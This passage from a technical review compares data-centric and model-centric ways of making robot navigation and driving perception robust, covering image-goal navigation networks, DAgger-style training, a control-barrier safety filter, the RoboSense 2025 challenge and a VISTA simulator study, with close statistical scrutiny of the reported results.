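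Replacing Theia with another pretrained encoder, DINOv3, made very little difference. Suomela and colleagues conclude that the image encoder was not the main bottleneck. Both encoders are strong, though, so the comparison does not show how the policy would perform with a weak one.

One experiment uses a single network with 21 datasets, and the other uses several networks with one dataset. Because the networks were compared only at 32 places, the results can't rule out that a diffusion policy would improve faster as the number of places grows.

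### Relabeling and reweighting

A team can also correct noisy demonstrations. *Learning to Drive Anywhere with Model-Based Reannotation* (2025) does this for the same kind of crowd-sourced driving. It uses a model to generate new action labels for each recording, then trains the policy on those labels instead of the human's actions. The paper reports that the policy works zero-shot in new environments around the world. The method can also label web videos, which have no recorded actions. The organizers of the Earth Rover Challenge, a competition for similar robots, offer about 7,000 hours of driving with labels made this way.

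Suomela and colleagues trained all their policies on the same data, so they compared network designs but did not test this kind of relabeling. Better labels might well change the ranking, because reducing the noise would also reduce the regression policy's advantage.

Their own training makes a different correction by giving turns extra weight in the loss. Sidewalk robots presumably spend most of their time going straight, as Kieto's simulated car did, and a policy can reach a low average error while handling turns badly. If turns made up 10% of the examples and each counted five times, they would carry 36% of the total weight.

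Loss weighting fits neither the data-centric nor the model-centric side, because sampling turns more often would have the same average effect. It increases the influence of the turns already in the data, including those with a wrong heading. Data from new places can add types of junction that the robots had never visited, which weighting cannot do. The zero-shot policy still failed mostly at turns, so reweighting evidently did not solve the problem, and part of the benefit of more places may come from a greater variety of turns.

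### Variety in robot manipulation

A similar experiment with robot arms reached nearly the same conclusion, with better control over the data. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a team based mainly at Tsinghua University recorded people using a hand-held gripper to pour water and place a computer mouse on its pad. The team collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments and trained policies on different numbers of environments and fractions of the demonstrations. They then tested each policy in 40 attempts across eight new environments.

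Scores in new environments rose with the number of training environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Using all the demonstrations from each environment instead of half made almost no difference. The team also separated the effect of environments from that of objects, which is hard to do in a sidewalk study. Policies handled new objects more easily than new environments. With eight training objects, they already scored above 0.8 out of 1 on objects not used in training.

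They then used the result to plan new datasets. For two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to reach success rates of around 90% in new environments. The plan was 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, each with a different object, or 1,600 in total. Sidewalk navigation looks much harder to cover, because more things vary on a route through a town than in a single task on a table, and errors have more time to accumulate than in a short task such as pouring water.

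The manipulation team used a diffusion policy and a large image encoder so that model capacity would not limit the results. The policy worked well on demonstrations that the team had collected themselves with some care. This is consistent with the idea that noisy data, rather than diffusion itself, held back the generative policies on the sidewalk, but the team did not report a regression policy for comparison.

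*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a wider range of tasks was more useful than more demonstrations per task, but that differences between demonstrators could harm learning. People perform the same movement at different speeds, and the policy has to fit all of them. Removing these differences substantially improved performance. If new sidewalk locations also bring new drivers, the measured 15% per doubling could combine a larger gain from the places with a loss from the drivers.

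Varied data may also help little without a suitable training objective. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, added DROID, a large and varied public dataset, to their robot's own demonstrations. With ordinary imitation learning, the extra data hardly helped, and the robot still succeeded in only about 20–30% of attempts from new camera angles. The same data helped much more when they added a second objective, which trains the image encoder to give similar features to different views of the same situation and different features to different situations. As with the discrete model in DriveVLA-W0, much of the benefit of the extra data depended on changing the objective.

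Suomela and colleagues needed no such objective to benefit from new places. One possible reason is that their robots were all of a similar type, with the camera in much the same position in training and testing, so the policy never had to handle a new viewpoint. Another is that the pretrained encoder may already ignore many irrelevant differences in appearance. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the second reason. Its policy had a 31% higher success rate on a real wheeled robot when trained in simulation than when trained on real recordings. The researchers attribute this to on-policy learning, which a simulator makes easy, and to an encoder pretrained on diverse images. Choosing such an encoder is a model-centric change, but much of the benefit comes from the variety of data that other people collected.

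## Five navigation networks on two real robots

Suomela and colleagues trained their own versions of ViNT and NoMaD on a single dataset before comparing them. A developer who wants a robot to navigate a building is more likely to download a pretrained network. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, ran five such networks on two robots without further training. They attribute the collisions they saw to training data with too few collisions and recoveries, and to the networks' lack of explicit geometry. The trial could not test either explanation because all five networks had both limitations. Two later studies on other robots come closer to testing them, each by adding one of the two missing elements.

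### Following a chain of images

In image-goal navigation, the robot gets a picture taken at its destination instead of coordinates. The picture is little help when the destination is far away, so someone first drives the robot along the route while it stores images at fixed intervals. This chain of images, called a topological map, contains no coordinates. On a test run, the network compares the live camera image with the stored ones and estimates how long the robot would take to reach each one. The image with the smallest estimate marks the robot's place in the chain, and the network steers toward the next image. A bad estimate can make the robot stop early even if its steering is perfect.

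All five networks learned by imitation and use only color images. They differ mainly in how they turn the images into a path. *GNM* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses two small image encoders followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. It was trained on 60 to 70 hours of driving by six kinds of robot. *ViNT* (Shah, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fully connected layers with a transformer, which weighs the images against one another. It was trained on over 100 hours of data from eight kinds of robot.

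In *NoMaD*, Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) kept ViNT's transformer but used diffusion to generate the path from random noise in ten steps. They hid the goal image half the time during training so that the same network could also explore without a goal.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built NaviBridger on the same idea in *Prior Does Matter*, but it starts from a rough path proposed by a second small network instead of from noise. In their analysis, the final error is at most a constant times the mismatch between the starting paths and the correct ones, so a poor first guess weakens the guarantee. The fifth network, CrossFormer, is a transformer for many kinds of robot, including arms and drones, with a separate output stage for each kind.

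### Collisions and false arrivals

The first robot, a tracked vehicle called Bunker, has no built-in collision avoidance. It drove 3.7 meters down a corridor toward a cardboard box, 28 meters around an office and 19 meters across a snowy parking lot. The second, a four-legged robot called Spot, has a built-in controller that prevents collisions. It climbed a staircase. In a 20-meter test called the arena, it also had to pass two open doors and enter the third.

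The table gives collisions for the first two routes. For the others it gives the average distance left to the goal, followed by the number of runs in which the network signaled that it had arrived.

| Network | Corridor, collisions | Office, collisions | Arena | Stairs | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 0.9 m, 2 of 3 | 1.0 m, 3 of 3 | 1.1 m, 3 of 3 |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 3.1 m, 2 of 5 | 0.4 m, 3 of 3 | 10.0 m, 3 of 3 |
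| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8.0 m, 5 of 5 | 0.5 m, 3 of 3 | 10.8 m, 3 of 3 |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 11.2 m, 3 of 5 | 1.5 m, 3 of 3 | 4.8 m, 3 of 3 |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | not run | 10.6 m, 5 of 5 | not run | not run |

Guerrier and colleagues report that NoMaD, NaviBridger and CrossFormer failed in the corridor at both collision avoidance and goal recognition. These findings are hardly separate, because a collision ended the run. In the corridor and the office, collisions and arrival signals add up to the number of runs for every network, so each collision also counts as a failure to recognize the goal. NoMaD's corridor runs ended about half a meter from the goal on average, so it may have hit the box because it didn't recognize that it had arrived.

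An arrival signal is also weak evidence that the robot has reached its goal. In the snow, all four networks signaled arrival every time, but with ViNT and NoMaD the robot was on average 10 and 11 meters short on a 19-meter route. In the arena, NoMaD and CrossFormer signaled arrival from 8 and 11 meters away, presumably after mistaking another doorway for the goal.

The paper concludes that the newer transformer and diffusion networks consistently fail to avoid collisions and that simple designs may be undervalued. The collision counts don't really support the first claim, since ViNT is a transformer and collided once in 13 runs. GNM and NoMaD each collided in five of 13 runs, GNM only in the office and NoMaD mostly in the corridor.

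NaviBridger's record is clearly worse than ViNT's. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as their nine against one in the office would occur by chance about once in a thousand trials. A split like GNM's five against ViNT's one would occur about one time in seven. With three corridor runs each, even three collisions against none would occur one time in ten. Repeating the same route also shows only how reliably a network handles that route. The case that GNM is undervalued is stronger for goal-finding, where it ended closest to the goal in both the arena and the snow, but it made only three runs in each.

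For the blur and sun-flare tests, Guerrier and colleagues altered the stored corridor images but not the live camera feed. This imitates a map recorded in poor conditions more than a robot driving in them. They tested only GNM and ViNT, because the other networks had already failed in the ordinary corridor. Across the two alterations, GNM recognized the goal in three of six runs and ViNT in five of six, compared with three of three each on clean images. Their claim that diffusion networks are fragile under distribution shift rests only on the snow runs, where NaviBridger got closer to the goal than ViNT did.

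### Shared causes and differing networks

Missing recoveries and missing geometry could both plausibly cause collisions. All five networks share these gaps, which might explain why they all have trouble, but not why NaviBridger hit something nine times in ten and ViNT one time in ten. Learning what recoveries or geometry would add requires comparing networks with and without them.

The networks differ in several ways at once. Guerrier and colleagues suggest that GNM found the right door because of its image encoder, but GNM also has different layers and different training data. The paper also describes the other four networks' encoders inconsistently, first listing three different designs and later saying that all four share one.

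The double diagnosis leaves out another possible cause, low image resolution. GNM and ViNT shrink their images to 85 by 64 pixels. If a fisheye lens covers 170 degrees, each column of pixels spans two degrees, and a chair leg three centimeters wide fills less than half a column from two meters away. More recordings of chairs would not restore that detail. Low resolution cannot be the only cause, though, because ViNT rarely collided.

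The networks' developers ran more controlled tests and found that both data and design had large effects. For GNM, Shah and colleagues trained the same network on one, two or four datasets and tested it indoors on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot that was not in the data. On moderately difficult routes, average progress toward the goal rose from 16% to 59% to 97%. The last two datasets added only six hours to the previous 39, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity here too. With all four datasets, the same score ranged from 26% to 95% depending on how the goal image entered the network.

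Shah and colleagues also trained GNM on all of ViNT's datasets to compare the two designs. On an unfamiliar four-legged robot, ViNT's longest drive without an intervention was 45 meters, compared with 8 meters for GNM. On a Jackal, a wheeled robot well represented in the data, ViNT reached 438 meters and GNM 427. ViNT's transformer evidently helped most where there was the least data, although a longest drive is a best case and could partly reflect luck.

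Sridhar and colleagues counted collisions for NoMaD and for a version of ViNT that used the same data and goal masking but output a single path. While exploring new places, the ViNT version averaged 1.0 collisions per run and NoMaD 0.2. Replacing NoMaD's image encoder raised its average to between 1.5 and 3.2. NoMaD had 30 passes through the data and the ViNT version 20, so the comparison between them isn't perfectly controlled. Still, a change of design can apparently prevent many collisions without recovery examples or explicit geometry. NoMaD collided more often in the corridor runs, three times in three runs, but those used a different robot, and exploring without a goal is a different task.

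### Training on the policy's own driving

Wei, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *NavOL*, supplied the kind of data that Guerrier and colleagues found missing. They started with NavDP, a diffusion policy that another team had trained on recorded simulator drives, and let it drive in simulated rooms. They used a form of DAgger in which a planner with a complete map worked out the correct path from the robot's current position at every step, and the policy trained on that path.

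Training took two days on eight consumer graphics cards and used 50 scenes. In eight new simulated scenes, the success rate rose from 42.2% to 69.0%. On NavDP's own benchmark, it rose only from 77.8% to 80.4%. Wei and colleagues then tested both policies on a real four-legged robot, with ten runs per place.

| | Office | Gym | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| NavOL | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

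A rise from 8 to 25 successes out of 30 is far too large to be luck. The network's structure stayed the same, so the change is mainly data-centric. It is less certain that the gain came from on-policy data in particular, because the new training also added new scenes, varied camera positions and a planner that keeps its distance from obstacles. Isolating the effect of on-policy data would require a comparison, missing here, with a policy trained for equally long in the same scenes with only the planner driving.

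In the main experiment, the policy drove 80% of the time and the planner drove the rest. When the policy did all the driving, success fell to 43.9%, hardly better than NavDP. Wei and colleagues think that a policy driving alone visits too many hopeless situations, which make training harder. This fits DAgger's guarantee, which holds only if the network can copy the expert even in messy situations. NavOL may also need the planner's driving to keep ordinary situations in its training data, because it discards each round's data after use, whereas the original DAgger keeps everything.

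Starting from NavDP also mattered. Online training from scratch reached 48.3%, so neither NavDP's original training nor the online training came close to 69.0% alone. Wei and colleagues' figures show that the improvement depended heavily on what the policy had already learned, although they attribute it to the online phase.

NavDP failed 22 of 30 real runs even though its camera gave it direct information about the distance to obstacles, so depth input was clearly not enough by itself. However, NavOL's success doesn't show that recovery examples would be enough for GNM or NoMaD, because those networks have no depth input.

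### A safety filter

A safety filter is a separate controller that checks each command from the navigation policy and overrides any that would break a safety condition. In *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) put one between a humanoid robot's navigation policy, which outputs a walking velocity, and the controller that moves its legs. The filter changes neither the training data nor the network, so this repair is neither data-centric nor model-centric.

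The filter uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive in free space, zero at the edge of an obstacle and negative inside it. It allows only velocities that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant, here 0.75 per second. The closer the robot is to an obstacle, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose h is the distance to a wall in meters, measured from the robot's edge. At 0.4 meters, h may fall by at most 0.3 meters per second. If the policy commands 0.8 meters per second toward the wall and 0.2 along it, the filter lowers the speed toward the wall to 0.3 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. At 0.1 meters the limit is 0.075 meters per second, and at the wall it is zero. A robot that always approaches at the limit follows h = h₀e^(−0.75t), where h₀ is the starting distance, which never reaches zero. Beyond 1.33 meters the filter does nothing, because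 the limit exceeds the robot's top speed of 1 meter per second.

Real rooms have more complicated shapes, so the filter has to build h from lidar measurements as the robot walks:

1. It removes the ground from the lidar points and marks the rest on a flat grid of 5-centimeter cells.
2. It widens the marked areas by the robot's radius, so that the robot can count as a single point.
3. It solves Poisson's equation over the free cells, which gives a smooth function that is zero at the obstacles' edges and positive elsewhere.
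4. It finds the velocity closest to the policy's command that meets the condition, and passes that on.

Compton and colleagues tested the robot with solid obstacles like those in training, with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out, and with thin tubes hanging at head height. The filtered and unfiltered runs used the same ten pairs of starting points and goals.

| Obstacles | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Average time without filter | Average time with filter |
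|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
| Hanging tubes | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

All six collisions happened in unfiltered runs. If the filter made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. Twenty collision-free runs with unfamiliar obstacles are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, so the case for the filter rests partly on the mathematics behind it.

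That mathematics covers only the obstacles in the grid. Lidar can miss glass, so Compton and colleagues had to cover a glass door and window with cardboard in one of their longer trials. The condition also assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, which a walking robot does only roughly, and it has no term for moving obstacles. Because the grid is flat, the filter could also block a safe route, although this did not happen in the tests. With a filter, avoiding obstacles therefore depends on the sensor and the software that builds the grid rather than on the policy.

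A filter also can't correct a wrong destination. Spot's built-in controller kept it from hitting anything in the arena, but most of the networks still failed to find the right door. A filter seems more useful for preventing Bunker's collisions, and Guerrier and colleagues already had lidar on their robots to measure position. But once a filter has stopped Bunker in front of a door frame, the network still has to steer around it. Training like NavOL's includes examples of this, so it would complement a filter. The humanoid needed little help, since it reached its goal in all 60 runs, including those with collisions.

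### Predicting the next view

In *NavWAM*, Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. NavWAM predicts the robot's next movements together with the images it should see afterwards and its progress toward the goal. In 24 indoor image-goal runs on a wheeled robot, they compared NavWAM with NWM, which predicts the results of many possible movements and picks the best, and OmniVLA, which predicts movements directly. All three started from the same places with the same goal images.

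| | Reached the goal | Drifted off | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWM | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| OmniVLA | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| NavWAM | 19 | 3 | 2 |

NavWAM had the fewest collisions, but chance would produce a split as uneven as seven to two about one time in seven. The operators also counted a run as a collision if they had to stop the robot for safety, which takes some judgment. The three systems also learned from different data. NavWAM started from a pretrained video model and trained on 185,000 simulated drives before training on any recordings from real robots.

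Azuma and colleagues isolated the effect of image prediction in an open-loop test on 30 recorded episodes. They trained two versions with the same data, structure and number of training steps, but penalized only one for wrong future images. The penalty lowered the path error by 16% over four steps and by 27% over eight. This is a purely model-centric gain, similar to the one DriveVLA-W0 showed for some cars, but path error does not directly measure collisions. Predicting images alone and then searching for a suitable movement gave about three times the eight-step error of the full model.

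One of NavWAM's collisions began when the robot turned too far left, probably because of friction at the wheels. The view no longer matched the model's prediction, and its next prediction was inconsistent with the scene. The robot followed the movements paired with that prediction and hit an obstacle. The simulated part of NavWAM's training data included only successful drives, so the model probably had few examples of recovering from such a turn.

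## Degraded sensors and unfamiliar vehicles: the RoboSense 2025 challenge

A network can fail when its input changes, for example when rain covers a camera or a company mounts the lidar at a new height. The resulting perception errors can be fatal, as when one contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The RoboSense Challenge, a competition held at a robotics conference in 2025, tested 143 teams from 16 countries on such conditions. The organizers' report, *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026), describes 23 winning entries and concludes that robustness often comes more from training procedures than from architecture.

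The competition had five tracks, each with its own measure. All scores below are out of 100.

| Track | What made the test hard | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving questions | Corrupted camera images | 43.5 | 61.0 |
| Social navigation | Indoor spaces with people walking about | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Sensor placement | Lidar in positions absent from training | 60.5 | 78.4 |
| Drone navigation | Matching written descriptions to aerial images of new kinds of place, after training that mixed aerial and ground views | 37.3 | 49.8 |
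| Cross-platform detection | Detectors trained on cars, used on drones and four-legged robots | 45.1 or about 35 | 58.5 |

Only the social navigation track was closed-loop. The other tracks scored answers, image retrieval or object detection, so their results are weak evidence of how a vehicle would drive. The sensor data was degraded only in ways that can happen by accident, not by deliberate attacks.

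### Questions about damaged images

In the driving-questions track, vision-language models received images from six cameras around a car. They had to identify what was there, predict what it would do next and choose how the car should respond. The second phase used corrupted images and counted for 80% of the final score. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the underlying benchmark, DriveBench, which has 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, darkness, water on the lens, motion blur, a dead camera and data transmission errors.

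Corruption-aware augmentation is the obvious data-centric remedy. A developer takes a clean image with a known answer, adds artificial fog, keeps the answer and trains the network on both versions. Fog doesn't change whether the car ahead is braking, so the network should learn to ignore it. A team from the University of Queensland trained on all 15 kinds of corruption and came fifth, with a score of 53.9. Its model correctly identified the corruption in an image 52% of the time, compared with 82% for the baseline, which had no such training. The two started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, but it offers little support for the method.

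The winning team, TQL, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pseudo-labels, which were answers with step-by-step reasoning written by a model with 14 billion parameters. TQL then trained the smaller model on official and synthetic data, balanced across question types, and combined several models by voting. Kong and colleagues report no results for this entry with individual parts removed.

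It is also doubtful that TQL's model was more robust, rather than better at driving questions in general. It led the baseline by 20.9 points on clean images and by 16.7 on corrupted ones. The baseline scored slightly higher on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, 43.7 against 42.5. The two phases used different questions, so the change in score between them is an imperfect measure of robustness, but the baseline showed no loss for a more robust model to reduce. On multiple-choice questions about what the corrupted images showed, TQL scored 53.1 and the baseline 78.6.

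Xie and colleagues had found that vision-language models can score about as well without an image as with one, because they guess from general knowledge and from which answers are most common. In the dataset they started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own behavior. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but some of the problem seems to have remained in the challenge. On the first phase's prediction questions, the baseline and two teams' systems all scored exactly 59.20. The simplest explanation is that all three gave the same answer to every question.

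The marking also had faults. Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), who came fourth, report in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* that longer answers scored higher, and that the system marked a bare "A" wrong but accepted "A" followed by the text of the option. Their own entry read the dataset's annotations, which list the objects around the car with their positions, information that a car in fog does not have. In their most useful result for the present question, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters with no other change raised the score on corrupted images from 40.6 to 52.8. However, larger models did not always rank higher, since TQL's entry, with 8 billion parameters, beat two with 72 billion.

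One of those was the runner-up, *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (Wu and Luo, 2025), which used no training and changed only the model's instructions, the images sent with each question and the settings for generating answers. In an ablation that added one technique at a time, close-up crops and an explanation of the camera layout added 7.1 points on clean images, and having the model reason before answering added 7.8. On corrupted images, the largest gain came from asking the model to consider alternative outcomes, which raised its prediction score from 67.5 to 95.5.

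The same team's official prediction score was 51.5. Its own scores on open-ended questions are within 0.2 points of the official ones, so nearly all of the gap comes from multiple choice. Yu and colleagues' results show the same pattern, with 67.4 overall in their paper and 52.9 on the leaderboard. Perhaps the organizers marked multiple-choice answers differently in the final round. Whatever the reason, neither ablation can explain the official ranking.

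### From cars to four-legged robots

The cross-platform track provides better evidence. A 3D detector draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in a lidar scan, which is a cloud of points. Teams had labeled scans from lidar mounted on cars, but only unlabeled scans from the drones and four-legged robots on which their detectors had to work.

*Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measured the differences in 51,545 scans. A lidar on a car tilts by less than 5 degrees, while one on a drone or a four-legged robot can tilt by up to 20. At 20 degrees, an object 20 meters ahead appears about 7 meters too high or too low. Sensor height also differs, so most of the surroundings are above a four-legged robot's sensor and far below a drone's. This is a covariate shift because the scans change but a pedestrian is still labeled as a pedestrian.

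Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-Platform Generalization*, dealt with it in three steps:

1. **Random tilting.** During training on car scans, their software rotates each scan by a random roll and pitch and moves the centers of the labeled boxes to match. The network sees familiar cars from the angles a walking robot would produce.
2. **Pseudo-labeling.** The trained detector runs on unlabeled scans from the robot. Detections with a confidence of at least 0.85 for cars or 0.55 for pedestrians become labels. Those below 0.2 count as background, and the software ignores the rest.
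3. **Self-training.** The detector trains on these labels, produces a new set and continues. Its confident detections teach it what objects look like from the new viewpoint, but its confident mistakes become training data too.

The team tried this on four existing detectors. The table gives their average precision on the four-legged robot, as a mean over cars and pedestrians. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

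| Detector | Car scans only | With random tilting | With tilting and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 43.7 | 43.5 | 37.2 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 27.7 | 42.9 | 46.7 |
| PDV | 26.2 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| PV-RCNN++ | 22.2 | 45.4 | 51.5 |

Tilt augmentation added 23.2 points to PV-RCNN++ but had little or no benefit for PointRCNN, so a team's conclusion about its value would depend on which detector it started with. Before any adaptation, PointRCNN scored 21.5 points higher than PV-RCNN++, so switching detectors helped about as much as augmenting the data. The two changes were substitutes, because all four detectors scored within three points of one another after tilting.

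Feng and colleagues note that the three detectors that benefited all sort points into a grid of small boxes called voxels, while PointRCNN works on the points directly. Tilting a scan moves objects into voxels where they rarely appeared during training, which may be why the grid-based detectors needed the augmentation.

Self-training then widened the gaps between the detectors' scores again. PointRCNN's loss came entirely from pedestrians, for which its score fell from 41.0 to 27.9. The confidence thresholds may be the cause, because a cutoff that suits one detector can let through many wrong labels from another. Feng and colleagues report no separate tuning for each detector and no repeated runs, so the drop may not be due to the architecture. Still, the result is evidence against treating adaptation as independent of the network. Liang and colleagues call their own, more elaborate method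 architecture-agnostic because it improved the detectors they combined it with.

Finally, Feng and colleagues changed PV-RCNN++ to propose boxes starting from templates of typical sizes and orientations. This added 2.8 points, for a final score of 54.3.

### Leveling the view

The winner, a company called Visionary, removed the tilt instead of training the network to tolerate it. Its viewpoint normalization first estimates the ground plane using RANSAC, a standard procedure that repeatedly fits a plane to a few randomly chosen points and keeps the one with the most points near it. The software then rotates and shifts the scan so that the ground is level and at a standard height, runs the detector, and converts the boxes back to the robot's coordinates. If a robot pitches forward by 10 degrees, a pedestrian 15 meters ahead appears 2.6 meters too high, and leveling the scan corrects this before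 detection.

Random tilting is data-centric, while normalization is model-centric because it changes the network's inputs. With normalization, the network does not have to use capacity to learn to tolerate tilt, but it fails if the software misidentifies a wall or a slope as the ground.

Visionary reports that normalization added 5.1 points and that fine-tuning on the challenge's data added 3.0. If both figures apply to the four-legged robot and can be added together, the entry would have scored about 50.5 without either, still more than twice the score of an unadapted PV-RCNN++. The rest of the improvement must come from a newer detector, pretraining on six public driving datasets, and test-time augmentation, which runs the detector on rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of each scan and merges the resulting boxes. Kong and colleagues don't report how much each of these contributed.

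The winner's lead over the baseline is unclear because Kong and colleagues report the baseline's scores inconsistently. Their leaderboard lists 45.07 overall and 52.65 for cars, but elsewhere they give 28.53 for cars and say that 45.07 was the score on drones. The lower car score is more likely, because they also say that an entry scoring 36.59 for cars beat the baseline. The baseline's overall score would then be about 35, and the winner's lead would be 23.5 points instead of 13.5.

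Some entries also adapted the network during the test. The Hunter team kept copies of its network from different moments in training and combined them with weights that depended on the incoming scans. This kind of test-time adaptation needs no labels and can follow conditions as they change, but the network on the robot is then no longer exactly the one the developers tested.

Kong and colleagues conclude that a standard viewpoint is not enough without adaptation to the new robot, and that the best results combined the two. The second- and third-place entries fit this conclusion, since both used self-training as well as geometric methods. But Kong and colleagues mention no self-training or other use of unlabeled robot scans when they describe the winner, Visionary. It seems to have won with normalization and a lot of labeled driving data.

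### Moved sensors

In the sensor-placement track, teams had scans from four lidar arrangements on simulated cars, and the test used six other arrangements. This difference raises the question of what counts as data.

The winners, Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), in *GBlobs*, argue that detectors take a shortcut. A detector normally receives each point's coordinates relative to the sensor, so it can learn where cars tend to be instead of what they look like. GBlobs describes each small group of N neighboring points by its mean μ and its covariance,

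Σ = (1/N) · sum of (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

where pᵢ is the position of point i. Raising the sensor by 30 centimeters lowers every pᵢ and μ by the same amount, so Σ, which captures the group's shape, stays the same. The description needs at least three points close together. Distant objects often return fewer, so the team used an ordinary detector beyond 30 meters.

This is a substantial model-centric change, and the entry scored 78.4 against a baseline of 60.5. In the team's ablation, however, GBlobs added only 1.7 points and test-time augmentation 1.1. The team ran the ablation on the four familiar arrangements because the organizers kept the labels for the others secret. Malić and colleagues expect a larger benefit on unfamiliar arrangements, which is reasonable but untested.

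Point Loom, the runner-up, reported that its changes raised the score from 87.9 to 90.4 with familiar arrangements and from 63.0 to 74.6 with varied ones. The gain was more than four times as large with varied arrangements, which is good evidence of robustness. The driving-questions track lacks this kind of evidence.

The third-placed entry, Smartqiu, kept the baseline's architecture. Merging several successive scans into one denser scan raised its score from 60.5 to 72.9, and mixing training data from different sensor arrangements raised it to 74.3. Kong and colleagues call both changes data-centric. But merging scans also changes the network's input at test time, so by a strict rule it counts as model-centric, and only the last 1.4 points come from a purely data-centric change. The winners merged ten scans too, so their 4.1-point lead over Smartqiu may be the fairest measure of what their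 other changes achieved.

### Training procedures and "minor" architectural changes

Kong and colleagues write that augmentation, pretraining, better sampling and better filtering of pseudo-labels often gained more than "minor architectural changes". Feng and colleagues' entry fits this well, since tilting added 23.2 points, self-training 6.1 and the new box proposals 2.8.

Social navigation fits the same pattern. All five winners built on the same navigation system, Falcon, and most left its policy network unchanged. One blacked out random rectangles in the depth images during training, to imitate people blocking the view, and scored 69.5 against Falcon's 62.5. Others replayed successful runs, adjusted the rewards or started from expert demonstrations. All five finished between 69.4 and 70.2. Since such different changes had nearly the same effect, the gains may share a cause, possibly just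 additional training.

Leaderboard rankings are poor evidence of what caused an improvement, because teams trying to win change everything that might help. They keep the changes that worked and often don't report the ones they dropped. No team had a reason to train a weaker detector on the best data, which would have helped separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

The comparison also unfairly favors the data-centric side because it sets some of the strongest known training methods against small adjustments to a network. A fairer comparison would set them against a different kind of detector, a much larger model or a new way of representing the input. In RoboSense, PointRCNN scored 21.5 points higher than PV-RCNN++, and the larger vision-language model brought a gain of 12.2 points.

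The organizers' other main finding was that geometry is the common bottleneck. This doesn't favor either route. Teams corrected for geometry by tilting the training scans, leveling the input and describing local shapes.

### Changing the weather and the network separately

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, ran a controlled study of a kind that a competition cannot. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds camera views from real recordings, and trained networks to steer on dry rural roads on summer days. They then changed up to three of five factors: place, season, weather, time of day and other road users. The test drives were short but closed-loop. A run succeeded if the car kept going for 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, without an error such as leaving its lane.

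| What varied | What stayed fixed | Average success in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of network | 14 summer recordings | Fully connected 36.9%, convolutional 40.4%, transformer 57.2% |
| Pretrained image encoder added to the transformer | 14 summer recordings | DINO 84.0%, CLIP 86.4%, BLIP-2 88.5% |
| Training conditions | Transformer, 5 recordings | Spring 45.4%, snowy winter 50.9%, summer 52.4% |
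| Number of recordings | Transformer, summer | Five 52.4%, fourteen 57.2% |

The paper attributes an 11.8-point gain to increasing the number of recordings from 5 to 14, but the 5 were made in spring and the 14 in summer. With the season held fixed, the gain is 4.8 points. Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer of similar size gained 16.8 points, and adding a pretrained encoder gained another 27 to 31. In this study, the model-centric changes produced clearly larger gains than the additional recordings.

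The range of data was narrow, though. Going from five recordings to fourteen less than tripled the number of recordings, while the driving companies' scaling studies multiplied their data by hundreds. More varied data also helped even the best network in some conditions. When Mallak and Maalouf added night recordings to the training of the BLIP-2 version, its success rate rose from 60.6% to 70.1% on dry city streets by day but fell by 2 to 4 points in two rainy city conditions.

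Averaged over the networks, moving from country to city or from day to night cut success by about 31%, while moderate rain cut it by only 7%. Combining changes had effects that testing one condition at a time would not reveal. Moving from the country by day to a city at night cut success slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting helps, while some combinations of a new season and night cut it by about 80%.

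The most accurate version uses BLIP-2 and takes about 2.4 seconds per decision, which is too slow for driving. DINO takes about 40 milliseconds and keeps most of the benefit. Mallak and Maalouf did not train the same encoders from scratch on driving recordings, so the difference of 27 to 31 points could come from the encoders' structure, their size or the images used to pretrain them.

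## Adversarial attacks and adversarial traffic

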